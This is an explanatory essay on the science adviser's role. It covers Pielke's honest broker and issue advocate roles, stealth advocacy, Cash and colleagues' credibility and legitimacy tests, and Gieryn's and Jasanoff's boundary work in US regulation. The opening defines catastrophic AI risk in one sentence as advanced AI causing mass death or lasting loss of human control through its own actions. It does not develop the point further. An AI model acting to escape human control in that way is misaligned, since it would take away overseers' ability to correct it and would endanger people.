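# Honest broker, issue advocate and boundary work: the science adviser's role, and advice on catastrophic AI risk

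## What does a science adviser do, and why is the role disputed?

A science adviser is a person or committee that gives a government expert knowledge to help it decide what to do about, for example, a pesticide, a flood barrier, an epidemic or an arms treaty. Few people doubt that governments need this help, but people disagree about how far an adviser should go. Some want scientists only to report their findings, while others want them to answer officials' questions, set out the government's options, or argue for one of them. The best-known guide to these choices is Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), and the classic study of how advisory committees handle them is Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990). The same disagreement now affects advice on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through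 its own actions.

### Channels of advice

A president or minister who appoints a personal adviser usually wants judgement as well as information, often in private and at short notice. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, an account of advising in Washington, officials tend to pick scientists whose politics resemble their own, because they rely on the adviser's political judgement as well as the scientific. Shared assumptions make conversation easier, but they can let political views determine technical policy. Rival advisers within a government sometimes balance one another. The President's Science Advisory Committee, for example, shared Eisenhower's and Kennedy's interest in a nuclear test ban and helped both presidents resist dire predictions from elsewhere.

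Committees work more slowly. *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the EU*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, distinguishes permanent committees from ad hoc ones. Permanent committees mostly serve long-term policy on a given topic, while a government sets up an ad hoc committee for one need, with a clear remit and for a limited time. Government scientists, who work in agencies or in-house research centres, answer technical and regulatory questions and produce knowledge on demand. Officials often turn to agencies in emergencies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers operational agencies such as meteorological offices well equipped for crises, and finds university scientists' expertise harder to reach at such times.

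For an international assessment, scientists from many countries review the published research and tell many governments at once what it shows and how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the most familiar ones. An outside witness, by contrast, speaks for no official body. A legislature invites a researcher to testify, or a regulator takes a written submission, and either may want the witness's own opinion of a proposal as well as the facts.

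The work varies as much as the setting. A table in Informed Futures' *Standards of evidence in policy advice* separates generating knowledge, synthesising it, and brokering it, or carrying it between researchers and officials. Advisers to heads of government score highest on brokering, whereas scientists inside regulatory agencies do some of all three. People also disagree about when the job ends. Piotrowski, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quotes an OECD report as saying that advisory bodies usually consider their part finished once they have given the advice, and speak up afterwards only if someone misinterprets it. Those who wrote the report told him they saw a lack of responsibility in this.

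### The neutral adviser

Science here means the systematic search for knowledge about the world. A policy is a course of action that a government commits to. Politics is the bargaining, persuasion and voting by which people who want different things decide on a policy.

Textbooks often describe policymaking as a cycle in which a problem emerges and reaches the political agenda, officials draw up options, the government decides, agencies carry out the decision, and someone evaluates the result. In *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023), the philosopher Joe Roussos points out that scientists take part in every stage. On climate change, they uncovered the problem, lobbied politicians to take it seriously, and developed options such as carbon capture.

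The usual picture of the adviser is much more modest. Roussos calls it the neutral advisor ideal and traces it to two ideas. One is the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in weighing evidence and accepting hypotheses. The sociologist Max Weber divided research into four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and using the results. Defenders of the ideal allow values in the first and last stages but try to keep them out of the middle two. On this view, a scientist may study childhood asthma because she cares about children, but that concern should not affect her verdict on whether a pollutant causes it. She may still prefer a theory for its simplicity, breadth or power to explain, since philosophers count these as "epistemic" values, which help in finding the truth.

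The other idea is a division of labour. Roussos illustrates it with two possibly apocryphal lines, Margaret Thatcher's "advisors advise, ministers decide" and Winston Churchill's remark that experts should be "on tap, but not on top". An adviser can follow one idea and violate the other. Someone could assess the evidence with detachment and then manoeuvre to take the decision away from the minister, or could defer to the minister on every decision but present slanted evidence beforehand.

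One reason to want neutral advisers is that wishing a conclusion true is no evidence for it. There are also democratic reasons, which matter more for advice. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois gave one in 1898. On the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's reading, which Roussos follows, Du Bois held that society supports science in order to guide policy in democratic states. For that to work, the public must trust scientists enough to let them do the research and then to act on the results. Du Bois thought people would trust scientists that much only if they sought nothing but the truth.

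Political theorists who worry about technocracy, or government by unelected experts, make a separate argument. They hold that a policy is democratically right when it reflects the values of the people the policymaker represents. If a scientist's own values colour the evidence, those values also influence the policy, although nobody elected the scientist and scientists are unlikely to be representative of the public. This can happen even when the minister formally makes every decision.

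These two defences can lead to different judgements of the same conduct. Values that enter a technical report unnoticed distort the democratic process but leave public trust intact. An adviser who campaigns openly at weekends but is scrupulous in committee may give the minister sound evidence that some of the public stops believing. Du Bois's argument, unlike the argument from technocracy, also rests on a factual claim about what people trust, which researchers can test with surveys and experiments.

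Philosophers have attacked the value-free ideal at length, mainly on the ground that accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. The division of labour has problems of its own. In a simplified example from Roussos, an official must replace the Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that protects London from flooding. The official wants the new barrier to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. The official asks scientists how far the sea will rise, and they reply that the rise is 66% likely to be between 70 and 90 centimetres. Engineers use that estimate to propose specific barriers, such as a cheaper one that copes with a rise of up to 70 centimetres and a more expensive one that copes with more. The official now needs a different number, the chance that the rise will exceed 70 centimetres, and goes back to the scientists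 for it.

So the scientists helped to write both the official's question and the list of options. This influenced the choice the official faced, though the scientists did not make the decision themselves. In *The Advisers*, Bruce Smith describes a related paradox on the political side: governments call on scientists for their special expertise, but find them useful only if they learn to play by political rules.

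### The linear model

The idea of a neutral adviser often rests on a belief about how knowledge leads to action, known as the linear model. In this model, scientists must settle the facts before policymakers act, and settled facts should make it easier to agree on policy.

An everyday case, adapted from an example that Roussos uses for another purpose, shows what the linear model leaves out. Two friends have an appointment across town and can take the bus or run. If they take the bus, they will arrive on time and calm in light traffic but very late in heavy traffic. If they run, they will arrive slightly late and sweaty whatever the traffic. A believer in the linear model would tell them to find out about the traffic and expect the answer to settle which option they choose.

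Suppose they do find out, and agree that the chance of heavy traffic is 30%. Each friend scores the outcomes from 0 to 10 and weights each score by the outcome's probability, as standard decision theory recommends. Both give 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving very late, so the bus is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to each of them. One friend hates turning up sweaty and gives running a 6, so she takes the bus. The other hardly minds and gives it an 8, so he runs. They choose differently even though they agree on every fact, and a better traffic forecast wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same choice.

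The linear model works when people already want the same thing. If both friends had given running a 6, a reliable forecast would have settled the matter, and many technical decisions in government are like that. The model fails when people rank the outcomes differently. It can then do damage, because people who believe that the facts dictate the policy have a reason to dispute the facts when they oppose the policy. The OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* (2015) notes that evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision, and that disagreements scientists once kept among themselves have become public disputes, which interested parties exploit to defend positions they already hold.

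### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

A science adviser needs both credibility and legitimacy. Credibility means being believed, with good reason, on matters of fact. Legitimacy means being accepted as fair and properly authorised to take part in a decision. Officials may believe everything an oil company's geologist tells them about rock and still object to her sitting on the panel that sets drilling rules. Both qualities depend on the audience, and the public, officials, politicians and other scientists may judge the same adviser differently.

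In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) added a third test, salience. Information is salient if it bears on a choice someone faces and comes in time for them to use it. A farmer deciding when to plant, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. In the paper's scheme, information is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, and a process is legitimate if people see it as unbiased and respectful of their concerns.

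Cash and colleagues argue that advice will have little effect unless it reaches a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy with several audiences at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience. It addressed questions of little interest to its main audience, the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and those countries largely ignored it. The early IPCC took great care over peer review and the vetting of participants, but it ran into trouble on legitimacy when participants from developing countries objected to how few scientists and perspectives from the developing world it included.

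Strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. Plant breeders in international crop research kept farmers out of their trials, fearing they could not standardise experiments with farmers involved and would lose credibility with other scientists. They kept that credibility, but the crops did not suit local conditions, or lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted, and the farmers, whom nobody had consulted, saw the process as illegitimate.

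Two audiences can see the same advisers very differently, as happened with a fishery in Atlantic Canada. The scientific committee that assessed fish stocks had close ties to the government's fisheries department. Cash and colleagues find that such ties generally make advice more acceptable to the managers who use it, but outsiders who think the department is political come to distrust the scientists too. In the years before the northern cod collapsed, the assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen. The inshore fishermen doubted the numbers and, above all, thought the process was unfair. The department later opened its assessments to more of the people affected, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility improved. These qualities therefore don't always trade off, since wider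 participation can improve more than one of them.

The evidence for the scheme comes from case studies. The 2002 paper compares four areas, from groundwater in the American Great Plains to fisheries in the North Atlantic, and also draws on a literature review and workshops. The group's later paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 cases, according to a summary in *Volcano alert level systems*. The cases differ in many ways besides the three qualities, and Cash and colleagues concede that they have no formula for balancing those qualities. The scheme is therefore better for identifying how advice can fail than for predicting which advice a government will take.

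### Pielke and Jasanoff

Roger Pielke is an American political scientist who taught for many years at the University of Colorado Boulder. When he wrote *The Honest Broker*, he had worked day to day with scientists for some fifteen years and had found that most of them did not know the scholarship on how science and politics interact. In *The big picture, science, and democracy*, a chapter of the book, Pielke (2007) explains that he wanted to bring that scholarship to working scientists, who faced growing demands to take part in policy. He holds that science can directly resolve political conflicts only in the simplest decisions, and that looking to it for political consensus in harder ones may make consensus less likely. Scientists therefore have to choose whether, when and how to engage, and he offers them four idealised roles. In *Four ways to take the policy plunge*, a review of the book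 for *Nature*, Rosenberg likewise began by observing that few scientists have any training as policy advisers.

Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at Harvard's Kennedy School, studied advisory committees at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration in *The Fifth Branch*. American regulators had come to depend so heavily on technical information that she saw their scientific advisers as an unofficial fifth branch of government. She wanted to know how scientists could have a stronger voice in regulation without taking too much control of policy. Her main finding, as she puts it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, was that advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than starting with one already in place. She has also asked who holds the advisers themselves to account. Jasanoff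 (2013) argues in *Watching the Watchers* that "speaking truth to power" is too easy an answer, because on the hardest questions advisers can offer only educated guesses and reasoned judgement.

Pielke mainly writes guidance for scientists, while Jasanoff mainly describes what committees do, though she also recommends reforms to their procedures. The two accounts are in some tension, because Pielke asks scientists to think about their role before they engage. If Jasanoff is right, even when a scientist has done so, the committee's members and the agency still decide between them what the role includes as the committee works.

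## What are Pielke's four roles, and when does each fit?

Pielke traces his four roles to scientists' beliefs, often unexamined, about how science helps people decide and how a democracy works. Sheila Jasanoff, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2008), explains that Pielke allows two positions on each question, which gives a table with four cells.

### Two views of science, two views of democracy

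Some scientists hold the linear model, in which the facts come first and policy follows. Those who hold what Pielke calls the stakeholder model think that science for policy is never free of values, and that the people who will use the knowledge should have some influence on how scientists produce it. A seismologist following the linear model maps a city's faults and publishes the map, while one following the stakeholder model first asks the city's engineers what they need to know.

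Pielke names the two views of democracy after two Americans, President James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the Madisonian view, democracy is a contest of interest groups, and an expert joins it like any other participant, using knowledge to advance a cause. In Schattschneider's view, experts set out the options and the public or its representatives choose among them.

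| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison:** interest groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider:** experts set out options, others choose | Science arbiter | Honest broker of policy alternatives |

A scientist who holds the linear model and Madison's view of democracy thinks that the facts come first and that interest groups will contest the decision, so she sees no reason to get involved in it. She is a pure scientist, who publishes her findings and leaves the groups to use what they can. If she keeps the linear model but adopts Schattschneider's view, she feels obliged to help the people who have to choose. She still thinks she can offer only facts, so she acts as a science arbiter, waiting for their factual questions and answering them.

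A scientist who holds the stakeholder model does not try to keep knowledge apart from its use. If she sees politics as Madison did, she joins the side she favours and argues for its policy, which makes her an issue advocate. If she sees it as Schattschneider did, she works out what the decision makers could do and what would follow from each option, then leaves the choice to them. Pielke calls her an honest broker of policy alternatives.

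These roles are ideal types, and real conduct only approximates them. Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because funders expect research to be useful. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), he allows that a new graduate student might be an exception if someone briefly funds her to follow her curiosity. The same person can also move between roles. In Pannell Discussions' *Science and policy*, the Australian researcher David Pannell reflects that he had played all four in his dealings with government, hardly aware that he was shifting between them.

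### Where to eat dinner

The book's first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, begins with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in your town, where you are the expert because you live there. As a pure scientist, you take no interest in the visitor's decision and hand over the government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which describes a healthy diet. As a science arbiter, you answer whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. As an issue advocate, you steer the visitor to your favourite restaurant. As an honest broker, you provide information on all the restaurants and let the visitor pick.

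Pielke told the story slightly differently in a talk that The Working Waterfront reported. In that version, the advocate sent him and his wife to McDonald's, and Pielke wondered whether the man owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there. The arbiter suggested three or four waterfront restaurants that served lobster. That counts as arbitration only if Pielke had asked for lobster and a view, because otherwise the arbiter made part of the choice for him.

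Choosing dinner is a low-stakes decision with plenty of time, but Pielke's second example, a baby with a fever, has higher stakes and less time. In March 2007 Al Gore, the former US vice president, told Congress that if your baby has a fever and the doctor says you need to intervene, you take action. Pielke noticed that the parents in this story have almost nothing to do. In a column from that April, reprinted in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015), he described four ways the doctor could act. She can publish a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fevers, which the parents may or may not read. She can answer their question about the risks of ibuprofen and acetaminophen. She can hand them a packet and tell them to give it to the child. Or she can explain the whole range of treatments, starting with waiting to see, and their possible consequences.

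Parents who know a lot about their child's illness and have time may want a long exchange of questions and answers with the doctor. If the child is close to death, they may want the doctor to do whatever is necessary without consulting them. She is then no longer advising, because the parents have handed her the decision. So how an adviser should act depends partly on what the decision maker wants and how much time there is, and the table includes neither.

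### The test by values and uncertainty

To judge which role suits a decision, Pielke asks whether the people concerned broadly share values and whether the scientific uncertainty is manageable. If both are true, experts should act as science arbiters when they are guiding a specific decision and as pure scientists when they are not. If values conflict, or if people dispute how certain the science is, experts should act as issue advocates if they want to narrow the options, or as honest brokers if they want to widen them. Pielke thinks most political issues fall into this second, harder group.

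Pielke defines uncertainty in *Uncertainty* (2007) as more than one outcome being consistent with what we expect. The uncertainty that matters most for an adviser is whether an action, such as building a levee, using a drug or imposing a tax, will do what people want it to do. Research does not always reduce this uncertainty. A study can reveal processes nobody had considered and leave scientists less sure than before, so an adviser cannot assume that waiting will turn a hard case into an easy one.

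A decision belongs in the harder group if it fails even one condition. In *Science and decision-making* (2007), Pielke describes a cargo jet and a Russian charter carrying students on holiday, which were flying towards each other over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. The charter's collision-avoidance system told the pilot to climb, and at almost the same instant a ground controller told him to dive. He dived, and the planes collided. Everyone on board had wanted the same thing, but that agreement did not help the pilot, who had two contradictory instructions and no time to find out which was right.

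Pielke's best-known thought experiment, in *Values* (2007), is about disagreement over values. You are in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is approaching. The group has to decide whether to take refuge in the basement. Everybody wants to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is heading, how soon it will arrive and how strong it is. Someone with a weather radio could largely settle the question.

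The same people in the same auditorium might instead have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. Their question would look the same, "What should we do?" Facts about foetal development or the safety of different procedures might be relevant, but no amount of new knowledge would lead the supporters and opponents of abortion to agree.

Pielke calls these situations tornado politics and abortion politics, and he thinks people use information differently in each. According to the list of contrasts reproduced in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, people facing a tornado want a comprehensive analysis to help them assess their alternatives, while people in abortion politics select information that helps justify a decision they have already made. Pielke does not think either kind of politics is better. Problems arise when scientists treat abortion politics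 as if it were tornado politics, because people then present their arguments about values as claims about facts. Most real issues lie between the two, and Jasanoff objects that an issue can move from one to the other as knowledge grows.

### A hurricane policy put through the test

Suppose a coastal state asks its scientists how to reduce the harm from hurricanes, a problem Pielke discussed in a July 2007 column. Almost everybody wants to save lives and protect property, but people are likely to agree much less about who should pay, whether anyone may build on the shore, and whether cuts in greenhouse gas emissions belong in hurricane policy at all. Researchers in 2007 were also still arguing over whether greenhouse gases had made hurricanes stronger. An arbiter cannot settle the question because people disagree about values and the science is uncertain.

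Some smaller questions inside it do pass. The state's treasurer might ask whether hurricane losses have risen, after allowing for inflation and for growth in population and wealth. Pielke had published figures on this in 2005. Adjusted losses were $91 billion in the 1990s, compared with $43 billion in the 1970s, $90 billion in the 1940s and $154 billion in the 1920s. An arbiter should report all three comparisons, because an advocate on either side could pick one decade to show a rise or a fall.

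On the larger question, the scientists have to choose between advocacy and brokering. A scientist who wants the state to ban building on the shore can say so openly, as an issue advocate. A broker would compare stricter building codes, better evacuation plans, limits on coastal building and emissions cuts, showing how each would perform if greenhouse gases strengthen hurricanes and if they don't.

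Pielke argued that energy policy could do very little to change storms in the coming decades, whereas adapting to them made sense whichever scientists turned out to be right. He described this as asking "So what?" instead of "Is it true?", and it shows how a government can act before scientists agree. But Pielke also narrowed the options in this column, where he was openly an issue advocate for adaptation. An official who worries about storms late in the century may still want to consider emissions cuts, and the evidence about the next few decades doesn't show that this official is wrong.

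### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke accepts advocates who are open about what they want, but objects to stealth issue advocacy, a phrase he credits to Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. A stealth issue advocate tries to narrow the choice while claiming to offer only scientific or technical advice.

In an interview for the Free Mind Podcast (2023), Pielke gave the example of people claiming that the IPCC says we have to cut emissions by 50% by 2030. The full statement is that emissions would have to fall by a certain amount if governments want a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, a target that politicians negotiated. When a speaker drops the "if", the political target sounds like a scientific finding. The interviewer then described a scientist who explains that without the cut we will probably miss the target, adds that she personally is worried about missing it,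 and concludes that we should stop using oil. Pielke called that perfectly fine. Both speakers rely on the same evidence and could want the same policy, but only the second shows listeners that her conclusion also depends on her values.

An expert can become a stealth advocate without meaning to. Pielke recalls a lunch with two members of the National Academy of Sciences who wanted to improve public understanding of their subject without taking a political side. He thought this was impossible because the issue was already deeply political. Each side had adopted some of the science as its own, so one of them would use whatever the experts said. For the same reason, he rejects the suggestion that his scheme needs a fifth legitimate role, the "science communicator" who only raises the quality of debate. Scientists in every role need to communicate, but he thinks the label leads quickly to stealth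 advocacy. This standard is strict, and it stretches the word "stealth" to cover people who are hiding nothing.

Money can have a similar effect on an arbiter. In *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), Pielke describes a vote by 32 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration on whether the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx should be on the market. Ten of them had recently consulted for the drugs' makers, and those ten voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. The committee favoured both drugs, but without those ten votes it would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against the return of Vioxx. Pielke sees clear evidence that the ties affected the votes. The votes are consistent with that, but companies may also hire consultants who already think well of their products. Either way, an official who expected a purely technical answer had reason to doubt that she was getting one.

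Stealth advocacy could do more damage than open campaigning because it draws on the trust that other scientists have earned as arbiters and researchers. In a passage quoted in *Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis, Pielke warns that if people come to see scientific conclusions as an extension of scientists' politics, scientific information will count for less and less in policymaking. That would include information from scientists who have no political aim. Disguised advocacy also leads opponents to attack the data because they cannot challenge the hidden value judgement, and nobody discusses what the government could do.

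Some American laws reward this behaviour. The same review points out that the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant once it finds that the pollutant endangers health, even if other measures would work better. People who oppose the regulation therefore have a strong reason to dispute the finding. Pielke mostly argues from cases like these rather than from measurements of public trust, and in the 2023 interview he treated the general decline of trust in institutions as a separate problem.

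### The fight over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*

Pielke's main case is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, published by Cambridge University Press in 2001. Its author, Bjørn Lomborg, was a Danish statistician who called himself an environmentalist. He argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed, and that business as usual with some gradual change would leave today's children better off. *The Economist* called the book one of the decade's most valuable on public policy. *Scientific American* called it a failure, and in January 2002 published a set of attacks on it under the heading "Science defends itself". Campaign groups set out to discredit Lomborg and his publisher. This did not surprise Pielke, who thinks campaign groups exist to do such things, but he was concerned that respected scientists joined in and that some threatened the publisher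 with a boycott.

John Holdren, a prominent environmental scientist, wrote that exposing the errors in Lomborg's book was "not a political act but a scientific duty". Pielke took this as an example of the linear model, in which the science has to be right before anyone can discuss policy. Under that model, showing that Lomborg's science was wrong would also defeat the politics of those who agreed with him. Pielke suggested that an honest heading in the magazine would have described one political perspective defending itself against another.

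He also included Lomborg in this criticism, because Lomborg had written that the best scientific evidence was the only basis for sound political decisions. One of Lomborg's critics made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *A Response to Lomborg's Rebuttal*, writing that the book presents itself as a disinterested inquiry while its implicit goal is to reduce the influence of environmentalists and scientists.

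The best evidence for Pielke's reading comes from two rare occasions when the two sides discussed policy, neither of which fits the linear model. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science on forests but agreed about what to do. They largely agreed about the science on climate change, yet disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, was worthwhile.

The attacks did not achieve much either. The book's sales quadrupled after the *Scientific American* issue. A Danish committee found Lomborg guilty of "scientific dishonesty" in 2003, but the country's science ministry overturned the verdict that December (Ebell, 2004, *The Skeptical Environmentalist Vindicated*). Ebell was writing for a think tank that had given Lomborg an award. Pielke believes the affair cost science some of its standing in political debate, but he doesn't measure the loss.

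Scientists can still correct errors. A reviewer who lists the mistakes in a book is acting as an arbiter, and Jasanoff defends Holdren on roughly these lines. Pielke objects to the further step of going from saying that the figures are wrong to saying that one side should lose.

### Intelligence before the Iraq war

Pielke applies the same analysis to intelligence agencies, which answer a government's factual questions much as a science arbiter does. The Bush administration wanted to act before Iraq could become a threat. It could have argued that the possibility of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction was enough to justify a war. But a costly war is hard to sell on a possibility, so officials looked for certainty. In Pielke's words, quoted by The New Atlantis, this "transformed intelligence into a form of advocacy". The administration and its agencies lost credibility when it became clear that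 they had oversold the evidence, and the administration found it harder to make similar decisions later. Pielke sees a parallel in climate policy, where campaigners can defend costly precautions without pretending that the science is certain.

### Open advocates and broad committees

Pielke thinks a political system works well when people fill all four roles, though readers of *The Honest Broker* often assume he wants every scientist to be an honest broker. He does think there are too few honest brokers. But in the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he writes that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy", and in 2015 he described himself as a strong advocate of a carbon tax. Brokers may even be unnecessary where advocacy groups together already cover the available options.

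He is more cautious about advocacy by official bodies. In 2005 the national science academies of eleven countries wrote to world leaders urging specific action on climate change. Pielke objected that academies which endorse a political programme may lose their value as a source of advice, because policymakers consult them trusting that they will not shape the science to fit an agenda. He also asked who a publicly funded academy answers to when it takes a political position. Finally, he thought the academies had backed a failing approach to emissions when they could have used their authority to introduce new options.

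Pielke often uses the ozone layer to show the value of new options. While some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the layer, others were inventing substitutes. Industry became more willing to support regulation once it had a workable alternative. Pielke suggests that the regulatory debate might have gone on much longer if the inventors had spent their time on it instead.

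Pielke thinks arbitration and brokering are jobs for committees. In a later newsletter version of the framework, also called *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he explains that experts often disagree about what the science shows and what a government could do, that everyone has biases, and that hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. Ideally, the committee has authority and good connections to policymakers. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, accordingly describes honest brokers as "more often organizations than people".

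A committee of several experts may still lack a range of views. In 2004 a panel of the National Research Council, part of the American academies, recommended that NASA use its limited space shuttle flights to extend the life of the Hubble Space Telescope. Many of its members had a professional interest in keeping the telescope going. Pielke therefore wants those who appoint committees to consider members' politics and interests openly. He points out that another panel of the same council advised against asking candidates about their party or policy views. Yet that panel had equal numbers of people who had served under Republican and Democratic administrations.

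### What an honest broker hands over

A broker's report sets out a broad range of options with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The former Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, produced such reports. According to a book review quoted by Impact Analysis (2009), the reports identified a range of policy options and showed how these related to disagreements over science and policy.

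The Hubble decision shows how such a report would differ from an arbiter's. Suppose NASA asks an arbiter how long the telescope will last without repairs and how dangerous a repair flight would be. The arbiter's report gives only an estimate for each and the panel's confidence in it. The report can be correct and complete even if NASA has overlooked a better option, because NASA didn't ask about other options.

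A broker's report on the same telescope would begin with NASA's options, such as sending astronauts to repair it, sending robots, or letting it fail and spending the money on a new one. For each option, it would give the cost, the danger to the crew, the observations astronomers would gain or lose, and the chance of failure. The arbiter's two estimates would be included here. The broker would also explain that one option looks best if NASA cares most about uninterrupted observation, and another if it cares most about the safety of astronauts. The broker would identify the options that the evidence rules out, but would not recommend any of the rest.

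Pielke makes the same distinction with a climate projection. In 2001 the IPCC estimated that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. An arbiter would explain how scientists arrived at that range and how sure they are of it. A broker would also say what the range means for each policy a government might adopt, which the IPCC at the time avoided to stay "policy neutral". Pielke thinks this omission leaves officials to ask advocates what the science means for action.

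Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists flights and prices without recommending a destination. An advisory committee has a harder job, because it isn't given a ready-made list of policy options. Its members have to agree on which options to include and which statements about them count as science.

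## What is boundary work, and how did American regulatory committees do it?

Boundary work means the arguments and practices people use to separate science from policy. When a committee's members agree that a statement counts as science, they also settle who may rule on it, because scientists usually answer questions of science, and officials or politicians answer questions of policy. The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term to describe how scientists defend their authority. Jasanoff then applied it to regulation, where an agency wants to restrict a product and the manufacturer disputes the science.

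### How scientists defend their authority

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noted that people already make this distinction every day, as when education officials put chemistry on the curriculum and leave out alchemy. He instead studied how scientists make it in public, and found that they describe science differently depending on whom they are competing with.

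His main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had little money and few jobs. They competed with the Church and with engineers for public respect. The Church had power over education, and its leaders called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital's patients and compare death rates before and after, but nobody carried out the experiment. Many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists, and when Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighting lighthouses, it followed its engineers' advice instead.

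When arguing against the Church, Tyndall described science as useful and empirical, because scientists check their theories against facts. When arguing against the engineers, he described it as theoretical and pure, a search for hidden causes that needed no practical result to justify it. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science has all these qualities and Tyndall emphasised whichever ones helped him at the time.

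In the early nineteenth century, Edinburgh's anatomists used boundary work against George Combe, who claimed to be a scientist himself. Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The anatomists argued that only trained experts could judge such a theory, while Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's belief that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for phrenology.

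Gieryn attributes the anatomists' hostility to the reputations and university posts they stood to lose. He may be right, but Combe's reply to Hamilton would have been poor even if nobody's job had depended on it. People can have selfish reasons for excluding a field from science and still be right to exclude it.

Gieryn's most recent case was from 1982, when Reagan administration officials feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet military and wanted to restrict what scientists could publish. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to Soviet weapons, so the government should not restrict it. The panel also hinted that universities needed more money, since America's technological lead depended on their research. Both claims can be true, because basic research often becomes useful years later.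 But the panel drew a firm line between science and technology to argue against controls, then blurred it to argue for more funding.

Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession wants to claim authority over a new subject, exclude rivals, or keep outsiders from controlling its work. His three cases illustrate the idea well, but they can't show how often the tactic succeeds. British scientists received more public money in the decades after Tyndall died, for instance, but many other things changed then too. In his later *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn added disputes over cold fusion and organic farming, and still found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else.

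### Regulatory science

Scientists are not the only people who do boundary work in a regulatory agency. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 to reduce pollution that people could already observe. Congress soon gave it the harder task of acting before harm appeared. The pesticide law of 1972, for example, required it to prevent "unreasonable adverse effects" on the environment. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, describes how this pushed the agency into making claims that nobody could yet prove. EPA could not wait for people to develop cancer, as the country had done with asbestos, so it had to infer the danger from tumours in laboratory animals.

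Jasanoff calls the knowledge that people produce or assess for such decisions regulatory science. In *The Fifth Branch* she compares it with ordinary research, and the main differences are these:

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a decision |
| **Deadlines** | Mostly open-ended | Statutory timetables and political pressure |
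| **Standard of proof** | Methods that other scientists accept, and statistical significance | Official test protocols and guidelines, and legal tests of sufficient evidence |
| **Accountability** | To other scientists | Also to courts, Congress and the press |

If an agency waits for better data, as a researcher with an ambiguous result can, the product stays on sale, which benefits the manufacturer. The law also allows an agency to act on evidence that would not satisfy a scientific journal. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could restrict industry without being certain of harm, because agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". In return, judges expected EPA to state its assumptions, disclose its methods and rebut contrary evidence.

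Regulators also use findings differently from researchers. Researchers build on one another's results, so someone who relies on a mistaken result may well discover the mistake. A regulatory finding usually leads to a decision rather than to more research, so Jasanoff argues that people can judge it only by how the agency arrived at it. She borrows the term "black box" from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who used it for a finding that everyone relies on without examining how it was made. EPA had to open its findings to public examination before scientists had finished arguing about them. Jasanoff also points out that regulatory science has to satisfy both scientific and political standards, so opponents can attack it on either ground.

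### How opponents take a claim apart

Suppose EPA announces that a pesticide causes cancer in people, based on a study in which rats developed tumours on high doses. The agency must assume that people respond as rats do. It must also assume some relationship between dose and risk to estimate the effect of the tiny amounts in food. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but the rat study proves neither, and the manufacturer can attack them during the rule-making, before an advisory committee and again in court.

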